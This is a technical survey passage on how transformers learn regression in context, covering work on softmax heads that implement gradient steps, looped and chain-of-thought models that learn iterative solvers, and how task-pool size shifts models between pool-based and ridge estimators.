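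To test whether training finds the pair of opposite heads, He and colleagues trained single softmax layers with different numbers of heads, starting from random weights. Each context had 40 examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and the labels had variance 1 plus noise of variance 0.1.

In every trained head, the matrix that compares inputs was close to ω times the identity, and the output depended only on the labels, scaled by μ. The values of ω and μ for each head therefore describe the whole layer. The last column gives the typical size of a score, which is ω√5 for these inputs.

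| Trained layer | ω | μ | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 1.2 |
| Two heads | ±0.13 | ±3.50 | 0.3 |

The two-head layer is the cancelling pair, and its attention scores are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Training with four heads produced the same predictor. One head was positive, two were negative and together played the opposite role, and the fourth had weights near zero and contributed nothing.

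The gradient step also has nearly the right size. On the averaged loss, the step size is 2μω, which comes to 0.887 for the trained weights. He and colleagues derive an optimum of

$$\eta^*=\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/n},$$

or 0.879 here. They obtained it from an approximation of the loss, but for Gaussian inputs it is exactly the best step size for a centred gradient step. The errors of the multi-head layers also coincided with those of gradient descent, but the weights are better evidence, since they determine the prediction for every context.

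The one-head layer is harder to classify. He and colleagues call it a nonparametric kernel method, in contrast to the parametric gradient step of the larger layers. It still predicts a linear function well because the inputs are Gaussian. Exponential weights shift the mean of a standard normal distribution from 0 to ωx, where x is the query, so in a long context the weighted average label approaches ω(w·x). This is linear in x for any ω, and μ only has to cancel the factor ω. With other input distributions, the same head would generally give a nonlinear function.

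A single head's disadvantage is that it uses finite contexts less efficiently. Under He and colleagues' approximate loss formulas, one head leaves about 27% of the label variance unexplained in their set-up (not counting noise), compared with 12% for two or more heads. The formulas differ only in that d/n is multiplied by e ≈ 2.7 for one head, so one head needs about 2.7 times as many examples for the same accuracy. This difference is smaller than the words "parametric" and "nonparametric" suggest.

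The theory explains why training produces heads with opposite signs, but not fully why the weights end at the sizes they do. With small starting weights, the gradient first pushes the sum of the μ's toward zero, which removes the average label, and gives ω and μ the same sign in each head. Later, higher-order terms equalize the sizes of the ω's. The approximate loss then keeps falling as ω shrinks toward zero and μ grows, so the layer approaches an exact gradient step but cannot reach it with finite weights. In the experiments, the size of ω did first rise and then fall. He and colleagues attribute its final value to details such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. Their optimality theorem applies only to the approximate loss, and only to layers in which all the ω's have the same size.

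They also describe the trained layer as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. For their data, the bound on this factor is about 2.1, but most of the Bayesian predictor's error is label noise that no method can avoid. Excluding this noise, the gradient step's error is roughly nine times the lowest possible error, so softmax has not enabled the single layer to do better than a single gradient step.

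The softmax divides by the number of examples in the context. He and colleagues trained layers on contexts of 40 examples and tested them on contexts of 10 to 100. Beyond 40, the linear-attention layer's error rose because its weights contained a fixed factor for 40 examples, while the softmax layers' errors kept falling. However, the softmax errors don't fall to zero. The two-head layer's step size stays at 0.887, so even with an unlimited context it predicts only 89% of the correct value.

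This benefit comes from normalizing the weights and does not require the exponential function. When He and colleagues replaced the exponential with 1 + Cx, (1 + Cx)² or 1 + tanh(x) and kept the normalization, two-head layers again learned opposite heads, with effective step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. With correlated inputs, the matrix that compares inputs was no longer a multiple of the identity, and the layer took a preconditioned gradient step instead.

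### Lookup, kernels and gradient descent on functions

Softmax layers learn other algorithms when trained on other data. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) studied a single softmax head in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, using linear tasks whose inputs all come from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors. Inputs therefore repeat, and the query usually matches some examples exactly. They proved that training concentrates the attention on those matching examples, whose labels are the correct answer. If some vectors are rarer than others, the head learns to answer queries about the common ones first. The trained head looks up its answer without estimating w, which is sufficient on such data.

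In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) trained a layer on several regression tasks at once, with one head per task. From specially chosen starting weights, each head specialized in one task and became a kernel smoother with ω near 1/√d. He and colleagues found a similar ω for their one-head layer, and they point out that with one head per task, no head can cancel another's average term. The layer therefore does not learn gradient descent in this case because each task has only one head.

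Kernels and gradient descent are not opposites, however. Gradient descent can also act directly on a function f instead of a weight vector. Each step then corrects f at the examples and spreads the corrections to other inputs according to a kernel K, which measures how similar two inputs are:

$$f_{k+1}(x)=f_k(x)+\eta\sum_i\left(y_i-f_k(x_i)\right)K(x_i,x).$$

This is ordinary gradient descent on w when the kernel is the dot product. If the kernel is exponential instead, the sum has the form of softmax attention without the denominator. An attention layer can perform one such step if its values hold the current errors, as in the construction for linear attention. But dividing the first step by the sum of the kernel values, as softmax does, turns it into kernel smoothing.

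In *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) gave theoretical and experimental evidence that transformers with nonlinear attention learn to perform functional gradient descent. They also showed that the best nonlinearity depends on the kind of function that generates the labels.

The exponential kernel, exp(x·x′), is a poor choice for linear labels. In the two-example context, gradient descent with this kernel eventually fits both labels perfectly but predicts 1.19 for the query (1, 1), where the correct label is 2. This happens because the kernel allows curved functions that also pass through the examples. The opposite heads in the experiments of He and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the nearly linear part of the exponential.

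| Paper | Data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Cheng and Liang | linear labels, inputs from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors | lookup of matching examples |
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | several linear tasks at once, one head each | one kernel smoother per task |
| He and colleagues | one linear task, Gaussian inputs, two or more heads | one centred gradient step |
| Cheng, Chen and Sra | labels from nonlinear functions | gradient descent on functions |

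### Replacing the softmax in a deep network

Most of these results concern a single layer. In their work on next-token prediction, von Oswald and colleagues asked whether the softmax layers inside a complete transformer also operate in the nearly linear regime. They trained softmax transformers with MLPs and layer normalization on sequences from linear dynamical systems with 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 or 60 dimensions, always with four times as many states as dimensions.

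They then replaced one attention layer at a time. For each layer, they recorded its outputs on training sequences and trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them from the same incoming activations. They replaced the original layer with this copy, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured the loss on test sequences.

Replacing a softmax layer with a linear copy raised the loss in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, the loss came to nearly match the original network's, except when the first layer was replaced. A linear copy of the first layer failed because that layer performs token binding, which requires attention to select particular neighbours sharply. In a smaller two-layer network, the copy's weights also closely resembled those of the softmax layer it replaced.

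The effect of dimension makes sense if the layers are doing regression. In a low-dimensional context, some earlier states are close to the current one, so large scores and sharp weights can help. In 60 dimensions with 240 states, hardly any are close, so a head does better by keeping its scores small and using all the states.

The test gives only limited evidence about which algorithm the network uses. Linear attention can implement gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method, so a linear copy of a layer is compatible with all three. The researchers also replaced only one layer at a time, and small errors that have little effect individually might add up if all the later layers were linear. Finally, training became much harder in high dimensions, so the large networks may have been less accurate to begin with, which would make any loss of accuracy from replacing a layer harder to notice.

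The MLPs and layer normalization stayed in place throughout, so a network with linear attention can still compute functions that linear attention layers alone cannot. Division is the most important of these for regression.

### Division by layer normalization

Fitting a straight line shows why division helps. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the means of the inputs and labels in a context, V the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the labels. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

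$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x).$$

Attention can compute the means, V, and C, since they are sums and sums of products, but it cannot divide by V. Gradient descent approximates the division by repeated multiplication. Its steps add up the series 1/V = η(1 + (1 − ηV) + (1 − ηV)² + …), which converges quickly only if ηV is close to 1. Layer normalization can divide in a single operation, as Akyürek and colleagues had already noted.

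*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (July 2026) builds the whole formula into a network with two layers of linear attention, two heads per layer and four-entry tokens. The first layer subtracts the means from every token. In the second layer, one head writes V and −V into two entries of the query's token, and the other head writes C(u − x̄) and its negative, both multiplied by a very small constant, into the other two. Layer normalization then divides the token by its standard deviation, which depends almost entirely on V because the constant is so small.

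Suppose V = 4, C = 2 and the query lies 1 above the mean input. The slope is then 0.5, and so is the required term (C/V)(u − x̄). With 0.01 as the small constant, the token is (4, 0.02, −0.02, −4). Dividing by its standard deviation, 2.83, makes the second entry 0.0071. If the context instead has V = 8 and C = 4, the slope is the same and the token is (8, 0.04, −0.04, −8). Its standard deviation is 5.66, so the second entry is again 0.0071. In both cases, a fixed output weight of about 71 scales this entry to 0.5. The query's label entry supplies the other term, because it starts at zero and becomes $-\bar y$ when the first layer subtracts the mean.

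This construction is only approximate because the sums include the query's token, whose label is zero. In a November 2026 follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, Hagiwara removed this error by masking the query out of the sums.

### Do trained networks divide this way?

Both papers trained networks of this size on contexts of 50 noisy examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target instead of the label. They also penalized the size of some weights to encourage simple solutions. To look for signs of the mechanism, Hagiwara checked whether, across 1,000 test prompts, 1/V correlated with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer's normalization.

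| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sums | include the query | exclude the query |
| Test error over ten runs | 0.00063 to 0.00267 | 0.000058 to 0.00318 |
| Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Error and correlation of the run analysed in detail | 0.00072; 0.91 | 0.000058; 0.97 |

So training can produce a network that uses layer normalization to do the division, but most runs show no clear sign of this. In the July experiments, the most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, and the paper concludes that there must be another way to solve the task. In the November experiments, the analysed run was the most accurate of the ten, but two networks with correlations of 0.35 and 0.46 had lower errors than one with a correlation of 0.99.

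Even the best November network departs from the construction. Its output fits the least-squares formula, with coefficients within 0.3% of the correct ones, but it spreads the calculation over many tokens. The query's token supplies the slope term, while the other 50 tokens supply most of the average label. Both parts also contain terms that do not belong in the formula, such as $\bar y/V$ with coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72, which cancel in the sum. Hagiwara attributes these differences to the many sets of weights that compute the same function. This is plausible, but the accurate output is not evidence for it, because the network was trained to produce that output. A more direct test would hold the normalization's standard deviation at its average value and check whether the predicted slopes become wrong in proportion to V.

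For comparison, Hagiwara ran gradient descent on the slope alone, with the means already given. At the best of five step sizes, the test error was 0.0426 after one step and 0.000061 after four, about the same as the network's 0.000058.

The comparison is less reliable than the close match suggests, because 1,000 prompts give a poor estimate of the average error after four gradient steps. At the best step size, each step multiplies the remaining slope error by about 1 − V, and V is usually close to 1, so a few prompts with unusual values of V account for nearly all of the average. A direct calculation for this data distribution gives an average error of about 0.0004 at that step size and 0.0002 at a slightly smaller one. Four steps are therefore probably worse than they appear in the experiment, which slightly strengthens the case against gradient descent.

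The network's small size adds little support to this argument, because two layers of linear attention can compute polynomials of the same degree as four gradient steps. However, the network must first subtract the means, which makes it hard to use this capacity fully.

It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to the larger regression tasks. With several input variables, the formula requires a matrix inverse, but layer normalization can only divide by single numbers. The Sherman–Morrison formula computes the inverse using only such divisions, but it needs one per example, so 40 examples would take far more layers than the 12 in the trained networks. The small networks also normalize only the output of attention, whereas GPT-2 models normalize the whole token before each attention layer and each MLP. For a GPT-2 model to divide by V, the entry holding V would have to dominate everything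 else in the residual stream.

A network could also use division to improve an iterative method. In principle, it could rescale each gradient step to suit the context rather than rely on step sizes fixed in training, which would make the method faster and less sensitive to the scale of the inputs. Layer normalization thus widens the range of possible algorithms to include both exact formulas and better iterative methods.

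## Looped transformers and written-out steps

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so each can do a different job. Gradient descent and Newton's method do not need this freedom, because they repeat one rule. A looped transformer has the same restriction. It applies a single block several times with the same weights, so its hidden state after t + 1 loops is

$$Y_{t+1}=F(Y_t,P),$$

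where F is the block and P the prompt.

Suppose the model is trained to predict accurately after 10 loops, after 11, and so on. The block then has to improve a wrong prediction and leave a correct one unchanged. Gradient steps and other iterative solvers both do this. A gradient step leaves the OLS solution unchanged because the gradient there is zero.

However, a network with shared weights need not use such a solver. A wide enough block can contain all the layers of an ordinary network side by side. In every loop, the first layer takes the prompt as input, and each later layer takes the output that the layer before it produced in the previous loop. After as many loops as there are layers, the last layer holds the ordinary network's answer, and further loops do not change it. A looped network can therefore reach a stable answer without refining an estimate. Even a block that does refine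 an estimate need not take plain gradient steps. For example, the two-step recurrent network learned GD++.

### One block in place of twelve layers

In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) looped a single GPT-2 layer with eight heads, softmax attention and an MLP. They trained it on four kinds of task from Garg and colleagues: linear regression, linear regression with only three nonzero weights, decision trees and small neural networks. The looped model had 0.79 million parameters, compared with 9.48 million for a 12-layer transformer of the same width.

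For linear regression in 20 dimensions, the looped model was trained with 20 loops, and the loss was averaged over roughly the last 15. It matched the 12-layer transformer and came close to ordinary least squares. It has fewer parameters but needs more computation, because it runs one layer 20 times instead of running 12 layers once. A model trained with only 12 loops did worse than the 12-layer transformer, and a single looped layer needed about 20 loops to do as well as eight separate layers. Separate layers therefore seem to benefit from performing different computations.

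Whether the model stays accurate beyond the number of loops used in training depends on how it receives the prompt. Yang and colleagues added the prompt to the hidden state again before every loop. When they supplied it only at the start, the predictions quickly deteriorated after the last trained loop. Adding it every time was not always enough, since models trained with too few loops could also diverge. With more loops in training, the predictions levelled off and stayed stable. This plateau is partly a result of the loss, which compares the predictions from many successive loops with the same label.

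In the looped transformer, probes for $X^\top y$ and the OLS weights improved with every loop, whereas in the 12-layer transformer they worked best around layer 10. This is consistent with the looped transformer keeping a running estimate of $w$, but the probes were nonlinear, so they might have done part of the calculation themselves.

The final accuracy is weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses. By a random-matrix calculation, 20 plain gradient steps with a suitable fixed step size leave less than 1% of the squared error with 40 examples, but around 15% with 20 examples. Shorter contexts would therefore better test whether each loop takes one plain step.

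On tasks with three nonzero weights and fewer than ten examples, the looped model had a lower error than the lasso, a standard method that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so favours solutions with many zeros. Plain gradient descent started from zero weights leads to the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, which rarely has many zeros. The same architecture therefore seems to learn a different procedure when the tasks change.

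Yang and colleagues found that the looped models' error leveled off well above zero, and that tripling the size of the inputs worsened the looped models' performance more than the 12-layer transformer's. They conclude that the looped models learned a procedure suited to the training inputs rather than a general algorithm.

### Looped linear attention

Linear attention again allows a more exact answer. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies one linear attention layer repeated L times, without an MLP or normalization. The inputs come from N(0, Σ) and the task vectors from N(0, Σ⁻¹). The labels have no noise, and there are more examples than dimensions.

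They left only two parts of the weights free: a matrix A that compares inputs, and a vector u that adds a function of the inputs to the labels. When u = 0, each loop takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, with A/n as the preconditioner. The layer cannot change the inputs, so GD++ is impossible from the start. Within these limits, Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the lowest training loss has u = 0 and A close to Σ⁻¹. With u = 0, the loss is

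$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I-\tfrac1n A^{1/2}SA^{1/2}\right)^{2L}.$$

In a long context, S/n is close to Σ, so A = Σ⁻¹ makes the bracket almost zero. The square root assumes that A is symmetric, which excludes the rotating preconditioners that *Context Collapse* found to be better for two shared layers. Their advantage shrinks as contexts get longer.

The best step size depends on the number of loops used in training. Suppose S/n has the eigenvalue 1 in nine directions and 3 in a tenth, and A is a multiple a of the identity. For a single step, a = 2/3 gives the lowest squared error. But this multiplies the error in the tenth direction by 1 − 3a = −1, so repeating the step would never reduce it. For ten loops, the best value is about 0.51, which roughly halves the error in every direction on each loop. Training with several loops thus favours a step that keeps reducing the error when repeated,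 whereas the single-step layer of von Oswald and colleagues needed damping.

This helps explain why models trained with two or five loops kept reducing the loss when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops, even on inputs with a different covariance. Their theorem about new covariances requires the context's covariance to stay below twice the training covariance in every direction, which is the usual stability limit for gradient descent with this preconditioner.

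The proof that A is close to Σ⁻¹ requires extremely long contexts. For two loops in ten dimensions, its conditions require about 655 million examples, and even then the bound allows A to be several times too large. The bound guarantees an error below 100% only with about 43 trillion examples or more. In experiments, A approached the identity (the correct Σ⁻¹ there) with far fewer examples, sometimes fewer than the number of dimensions. A probably matched the identity only up to an overall scale factor, because the best step size for such short contexts is well below 1.

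Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that training gets near the minimum if Σ is the identity, u stays at zero and gradient flow changes only A. The loss ℓ is not convex in A, but they showed that its gradient cannot vanish while the loss is large:

$$\|\nabla\ell(A)\|^2\ge\tfrac1{16}\,\ell(A)^{2-1/L}.$$

The inequality holds until ℓ reaches a floor that depends on the context length. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that this floor is higher than the loss of a single gradient step, so the 2024 result does not prove that looping helps. Using tighter estimates, they show that looping beats a single step once the number of examples exceeds the dimension by logarithmic factors. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2025) shows that looped linear attention can reach a small error with a number of examples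 proportional to the dimension if the condition number stays constant.

### Writing out the weight vector

A looped transformer keeps its intermediate results inside the network. Language models can also write intermediate results into their own input before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. Huang and colleagues applied this to regression. Their model has to output the weight vector w itself, and each estimate it writes becomes a new token that it can use to compute the next estimate.

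The teacher in these experiments is gradient descent with a fixed step size η. One layer of linear attention can compute its update, $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (w_t\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$. The token for the current estimate contains $w_t$ and a constant 1, so its attention score with example i can equal the error $w_t\cdot x_i-y_i$. The value of example i is −ηxᵢ. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the errors are instead the values, and the inputs determine the scores.

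During training, the model sees the teacher's estimates so far and learns to output the next one. Only the last target is the true w. Huang and colleagues trained a single layer from random weights on 20 examples in ten dimensions, with η = 0.4. Almost all weights outside the construction went to zero, and those in it had the right proportions. Because these weights determine every written step, they identify the algorithm as well as the weights of one layer of linear attention do on ordinary regression.

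The result shows that training can teach this layer a gradient step, but it is not evidence that the layer tends to learn gradient descent rather than other algorithms. The layer can also apply the step repeatedly to its own estimates. At test time it no longer receives the teacher's estimates, so small errors could have built up, but Huang and colleagues proved that they stay under control, even over more steps than in training. Without written-out steps, the best single layer would leave about 35% of the squared error in w at these sizes.

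### From gradient descent to the heavy-ball method

In October 2026, Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, added a second training stage. The first stage uses the same kind of teacher. In the second, the model builds on its own estimates, and the loss compares every one of them with the true w. The resulting estimates closely follow the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous change to each gradient step:

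$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\alpha_t}{n}\,(Sw_t-X^\top y)+\beta_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

The two-example context shows why scoring every estimate favours this momentum term. With the factor 1/n left out, the best first step has size 5/17 and leaves a squared error in w of 0.53. A heavy-ball step with α = 0.85 and β = 0.36 then reaches (1, 1) exactly. Plain gradient descent can also reach (1, 1) in two steps, with sizes ¼ and 1, but its squared error after the first step is then at least 0.56, so it cannot achieve the lowest possible error after each step.

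More generally, t gradient-type steps multiply $X^\top y$ by a polynomial in S. For each t, one such polynomial has the lowest expected error. Cai and Cao use the fact that the heavy-ball method, with suitable coefficients, produces the lowest-error polynomial at every step.

The trained layer computes these estimates differently from the heavy-ball formula. Each written step has a position marker, which lets the layer add any learned mixture of all earlier estimates, while its gradient term has the same coefficient at every step. Even so, Cai and Cao proved that in the second half of the sequence, the model's estimate at step t + 1 is close to the heavy-ball estimate at step t.

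The theorem covers very few steps in practice, because their number grows only like the fourth root of log d. Ignoring constant factors, this is about two steps for a million dimensions. The experiments are more persuasive on this point. They used 24 steps, random starting weights, and contexts of either 32 examples in 16 dimensions or 24 examples in 12 dimensions.

| Training | Resulting estimates |
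|---|---|
| Both stages | close to a well-tuned heavy-ball method |
| First stage only | similar to gradient descent |
| Both stages, no position markers | similar to gradient descent |
| Second stage only | training failed, with non-finite gradients |

The model learned the acceleration without a heavy-ball teacher, though it needed gradient descent as a starting point. Its position markers fix the maximum number of steps in advance, so unlike the model of Huang and colleagues, it cannot simply continue past its training length.

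### A softmax layer that departs from its teacher

A model can also end up with a different algorithm while its teacher is still in place. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, published in May 2026, considered labels that are +1 or −1 depending on the sign of w·x. Only the direction of w matters in this task. For a candidate w, the loss on the context is

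$$\ell(w)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}.$$

The teacher takes one plain gradient step, w − α∇ℓ(w), from a random starting vector. The student is a single softmax attention layer, and it learns the update

$$w\leftarrow w-a\,\frac{\nabla\ell(w)}{\ell(w)}.$$

Zhang and Cao call this normalized gradient descent, though the name often refers to dividing by the length of the gradient instead. The gradient of ℓ weights each vector $y_ix_i$ by an exponential. Dividing by ℓ makes these weights sum to one, so that a softmax with scores $-y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ can compute them.

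The layer therefore cannot copy its teacher exactly, but it can get close on the training data. For standard normal inputs and random starting vectors of length 1, ℓ is typically about 1.65. Zhang and Cao proved that training leads to a ≈ 1.65α, which roughly cancels the division by ℓ. In their experiments, the learned weights also had the predicted pattern and size.

The difference matters when the layer runs in a loop. As w fits the examples better, ℓ and its gradient shrink, so plain gradient descent slows down. At ℓ = 0.01, the student's step is 165 times as large as the teacher's would be at the same point. On new input distributions, the looped layer's estimates stayed very close to those of normalized gradient descent and improved faster than those of plain gradient descent, although the layer had been trained on only a single step.

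The softmax imposed the normalization, which happens to help when the step is repeated, so the result doesn't show that the layer learned a better algorithm than its teacher's. Zhang and Cao also trained models with 5, 10 and 20 loops from scratch, using the true direction of w as the target and no teacher. The 20-loop model, whose weights they show, developed the same pattern, so the teacher does not seem to be necessary for this architecture.

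### Algorithms found without a teacher

The significance of such a discovery depends on what else the model could have learned. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained their looped model without a teacher, but they restricted its weights, which left mainly the preconditioner to learn. The layer in Cai and Cao's second stage had more freedom because it could combine all earlier estimates in any proportion.

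Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, published in June 2026, provide another case without a teacher. Their task is to find the direction in which the data vary most, which is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue. The model is a loop of linear attention with a normalization that sets each token's length to 1. Starting from a random vector a, each loop performs

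$$a\leftarrow\frac{(I+\rho S)\,a}{\|(I+\rho S)\,a\|}.$$

Training rewards only closeness to the right direction. Wu and colleagues proved that ρ then grows without limit, so the update approaches Sa divided by its length. This is the update used in the power method, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector. Without normalization, ρ settles at a finite value even when the model is trained to match one step of the power method, and the looped model converges more slowly.

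The symmetry of the data and the chosen starting weights keep the layer in this form throughout training, so training only has to determine ρ. The result shows that normalization, which most regression theorems leave out, can change which version of an iterative method the model learns, though it does not directly concern regression.

The word "optimizer" can also mean much less than in these examples. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) rewrites the loops of several language models as gradient steps with weight decay. In the simplest case, the "gradient" is minus the block's own output, and full weight decay removes the old state, so any looped block fits this description, whatever it has learned. Changes based on the framework improved the language models, but it is a way to design loops and provides no evidence that a trained network minimizes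 the regression loss on its context.

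## Number and variety of training tasks

Most of the networks described so far were trained on prompts that each used a new weight vector. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked what a transformer learns when its training prompts reuse the same vectors. They drew M vectors from a standard normal distribution and trained the transformer only on tasks from this pool, with fresh inputs and label noise in every prompt. They then tested it on vectors from the pool and on new vectors from the same distribution.

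### The pool estimator and ridge regression

With a finite pool, ridge regression no longer has the lowest training loss. The hidden vector must be one of $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, so the best estimate is an average of these vectors in which each counts according to how well it explains the labels:

$$\hat w_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_l e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}.$$

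Here $E_i$ is the sum of the squared errors of $w^{(i)}$ on the context. For new vectors, the best estimate is still ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(S+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y$.

Raventós and colleagues call the first estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error, but "pool estimator" is more descriptive.

Suppose the pool contains only (2, 0) and (0, 1), and σ² = 1. The context has two examples, x = (1, 0) with y = 1 and x = (0, 2) with y = 2. Both fit w = (1, 1), which is not in the pool. The predictions of (2, 0) are off by 1 and 2, while those of (0, 1) are off by 1 and 0, so the two vectors get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The table gives both estimates and their predictions for the query (1, 1). The second row repeats the two examples ten times, and the last row changes the labels to 0 and 2, which fit the pool vector (0, 1).

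| Hidden vector | Examples | Pool estimator | Ridge regression | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), new | 2 | (0.24, 0.88), predicts 1.12 | (0.50, 0.80), predicts 1.30 | 2 |
| (1, 1), new | 20 | (0.00, 1.00), predicts 1.00 | (0.91, 0.98), predicts 1.88 | 2 |
| (0, 1), in the pool | 2 | (0.04, 0.98), predicts 1.02 | (0.00, 0.80), predicts 0.80 | 1 |

With more examples, ridge regression gets close to the right answer on the new task, while the pool estimator converges to the wrong vector. The pool estimator is better on the pool task.

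### The threshold

Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional tasks with up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each. With pools of up to about 64 vectors, it performed like the pool estimator, doing well on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools it moved toward ridge regression, and it did so at much smaller pool sizes than the pool estimator did.

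To see where this change would settle with more training, the researchers increased the batch size or the number of steps. More prompts per task should favour the pool estimator at every pool size, but they did so only for pools below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors (16,384 and 32,768). Above it, more training made the predictions more similar to ridge regression on both the pool and new tasks.

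At 2¹⁵ vectors, each vector had appeared in about 3,900 prompts, and the two estimators still differed clearly. By a rough calculation, 16 examples provide about 22 bits of information about w, more than the 15 bits needed to identify one vector among 2¹⁵.

The pool estimator had a lower training loss than ridge regression in this experiment, but the trained network still matched ridge regression. This match is more informative than the same result in experiments with unlimited tasks, where ridge regression has the lowest possible loss. The network also did as well as ridge regression on vectors halfway between two pool vectors, which are far from anything in training.

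Networks trained on large pools of vectors had weights in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks, so moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other did not raise the loss much. When the pool had fewer than 2¹³ vectors, the loss rose a lot along this line. This is evidence that large pools and unlimited tasks produce the same kind of solution, but it doesn't show which algorithm computes the ridge prediction.

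One explanation for the threshold is that the network runs out of room to store the vectors. A smaller network, with half the layers and half the width, had about an eighth as many parameters and a threshold about an eighth as high, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Making this network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger network had no effect, so storage cannot be the whole explanation. The transformer also does more than compute a blurred version of the pool estimator. When Raventós and colleagues replaced each pool vector in that estimator with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible size, the transformer still did better on new tasks.

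The threshold also depends on the training set-up. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Doubling the task dimension roughly doubled the threshold, to about 2¹⁶ in 32 dimensions. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Ridge regression as a passing stage

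Below the threshold, the algorithm can change during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on pools of different sizes and measured their loss on new tasks throughout training. For pools of 16 to 128 vectors, this loss first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the pool estimator. They call this pattern "transient ridge".

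| Vectors in the pool | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour after 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | pool estimator |
| 64 | 9,200 | pool estimator |
| 128 | 14,700 | pool estimator |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 4,096 | 150,000 | ridge regression |

The 128-vector network was close to ridge regression at step 14,700 but was specialized to its training tasks at step 150,000. Reports of what a transformer learns from a limited set of tasks therefore need to say how long it was trained.

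These networks showed ridge-like behaviour at the end of training when trained on 362 or more vectors, a threshold far below the 2¹⁴ that Raventós and colleagues found. Part of the difference arises because Carroll and colleagues classified networks by their final behaviour, while Raventós and colleagues looked at the direction in which further training moved them. The two studies also used networks of different shapes and labels with different amounts of noise, so neither number is a general constant.

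Carroll and colleagues also compared the outputs of all their networks on the same 512 prompts and plotted how they changed along the two directions of greatest variation. For medium-sized pools, the paths bent toward ridge regression before turning to the pool estimator. These two directions cover only 27.5% of the variation, and the paper acknowledges that even random paths can bend in such plots. The rise in loss on new tasks is more reliable evidence.

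Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. After n training samples, a solution with average loss ℓ has a cost of approximately

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n,$$

where λ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. The solution with the lowest cost is the most probable one. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than the pool estimator but a λ that is 50 lower. Ridge regression then has the lower cost up to about 54,500 samples. If a larger pool shrinks the loss difference to 0.001, it keeps this advantage up to about 670,000.

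To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ from how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. As predicted, λ grew with the pool size and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient ridge appeared. But it stopped growing for pools of more than 32 vectors, although a network that stores more vectors should be more complex. They suggest that the networks trained on larger pools may have only partly approximated the pool estimator. Another limitation is that the formula describes Bayesian inference, not the gradient-based training used for these networks.

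### Would longer training always lead to the pool estimator?

The trade-off implies that a transformer trained on any finite pool of tasks should eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, since the loss term grows faster than the complexity term. Carroll and colleagues did not see this above their threshold and did not establish why. Raventós and colleagues extended the training of their smaller network to two million steps, and its threshold did not change.

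Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, are more sceptical of a permanent threshold. They describe a transformer's prediction as

$$\hat y=\pi\,\hat y_{\text{pool}}+(1-\pi)\,\hat y_{\text{ridge}},\qquad \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L-C,$$

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the pool estimator's advantage in training loss, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated C by compressing each estimator's code and stored vectors. Only three numbers were fitted to the transformers' outputs: α, γ and an exponent inside C. Across their linear regression experiments, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the predictions on average.

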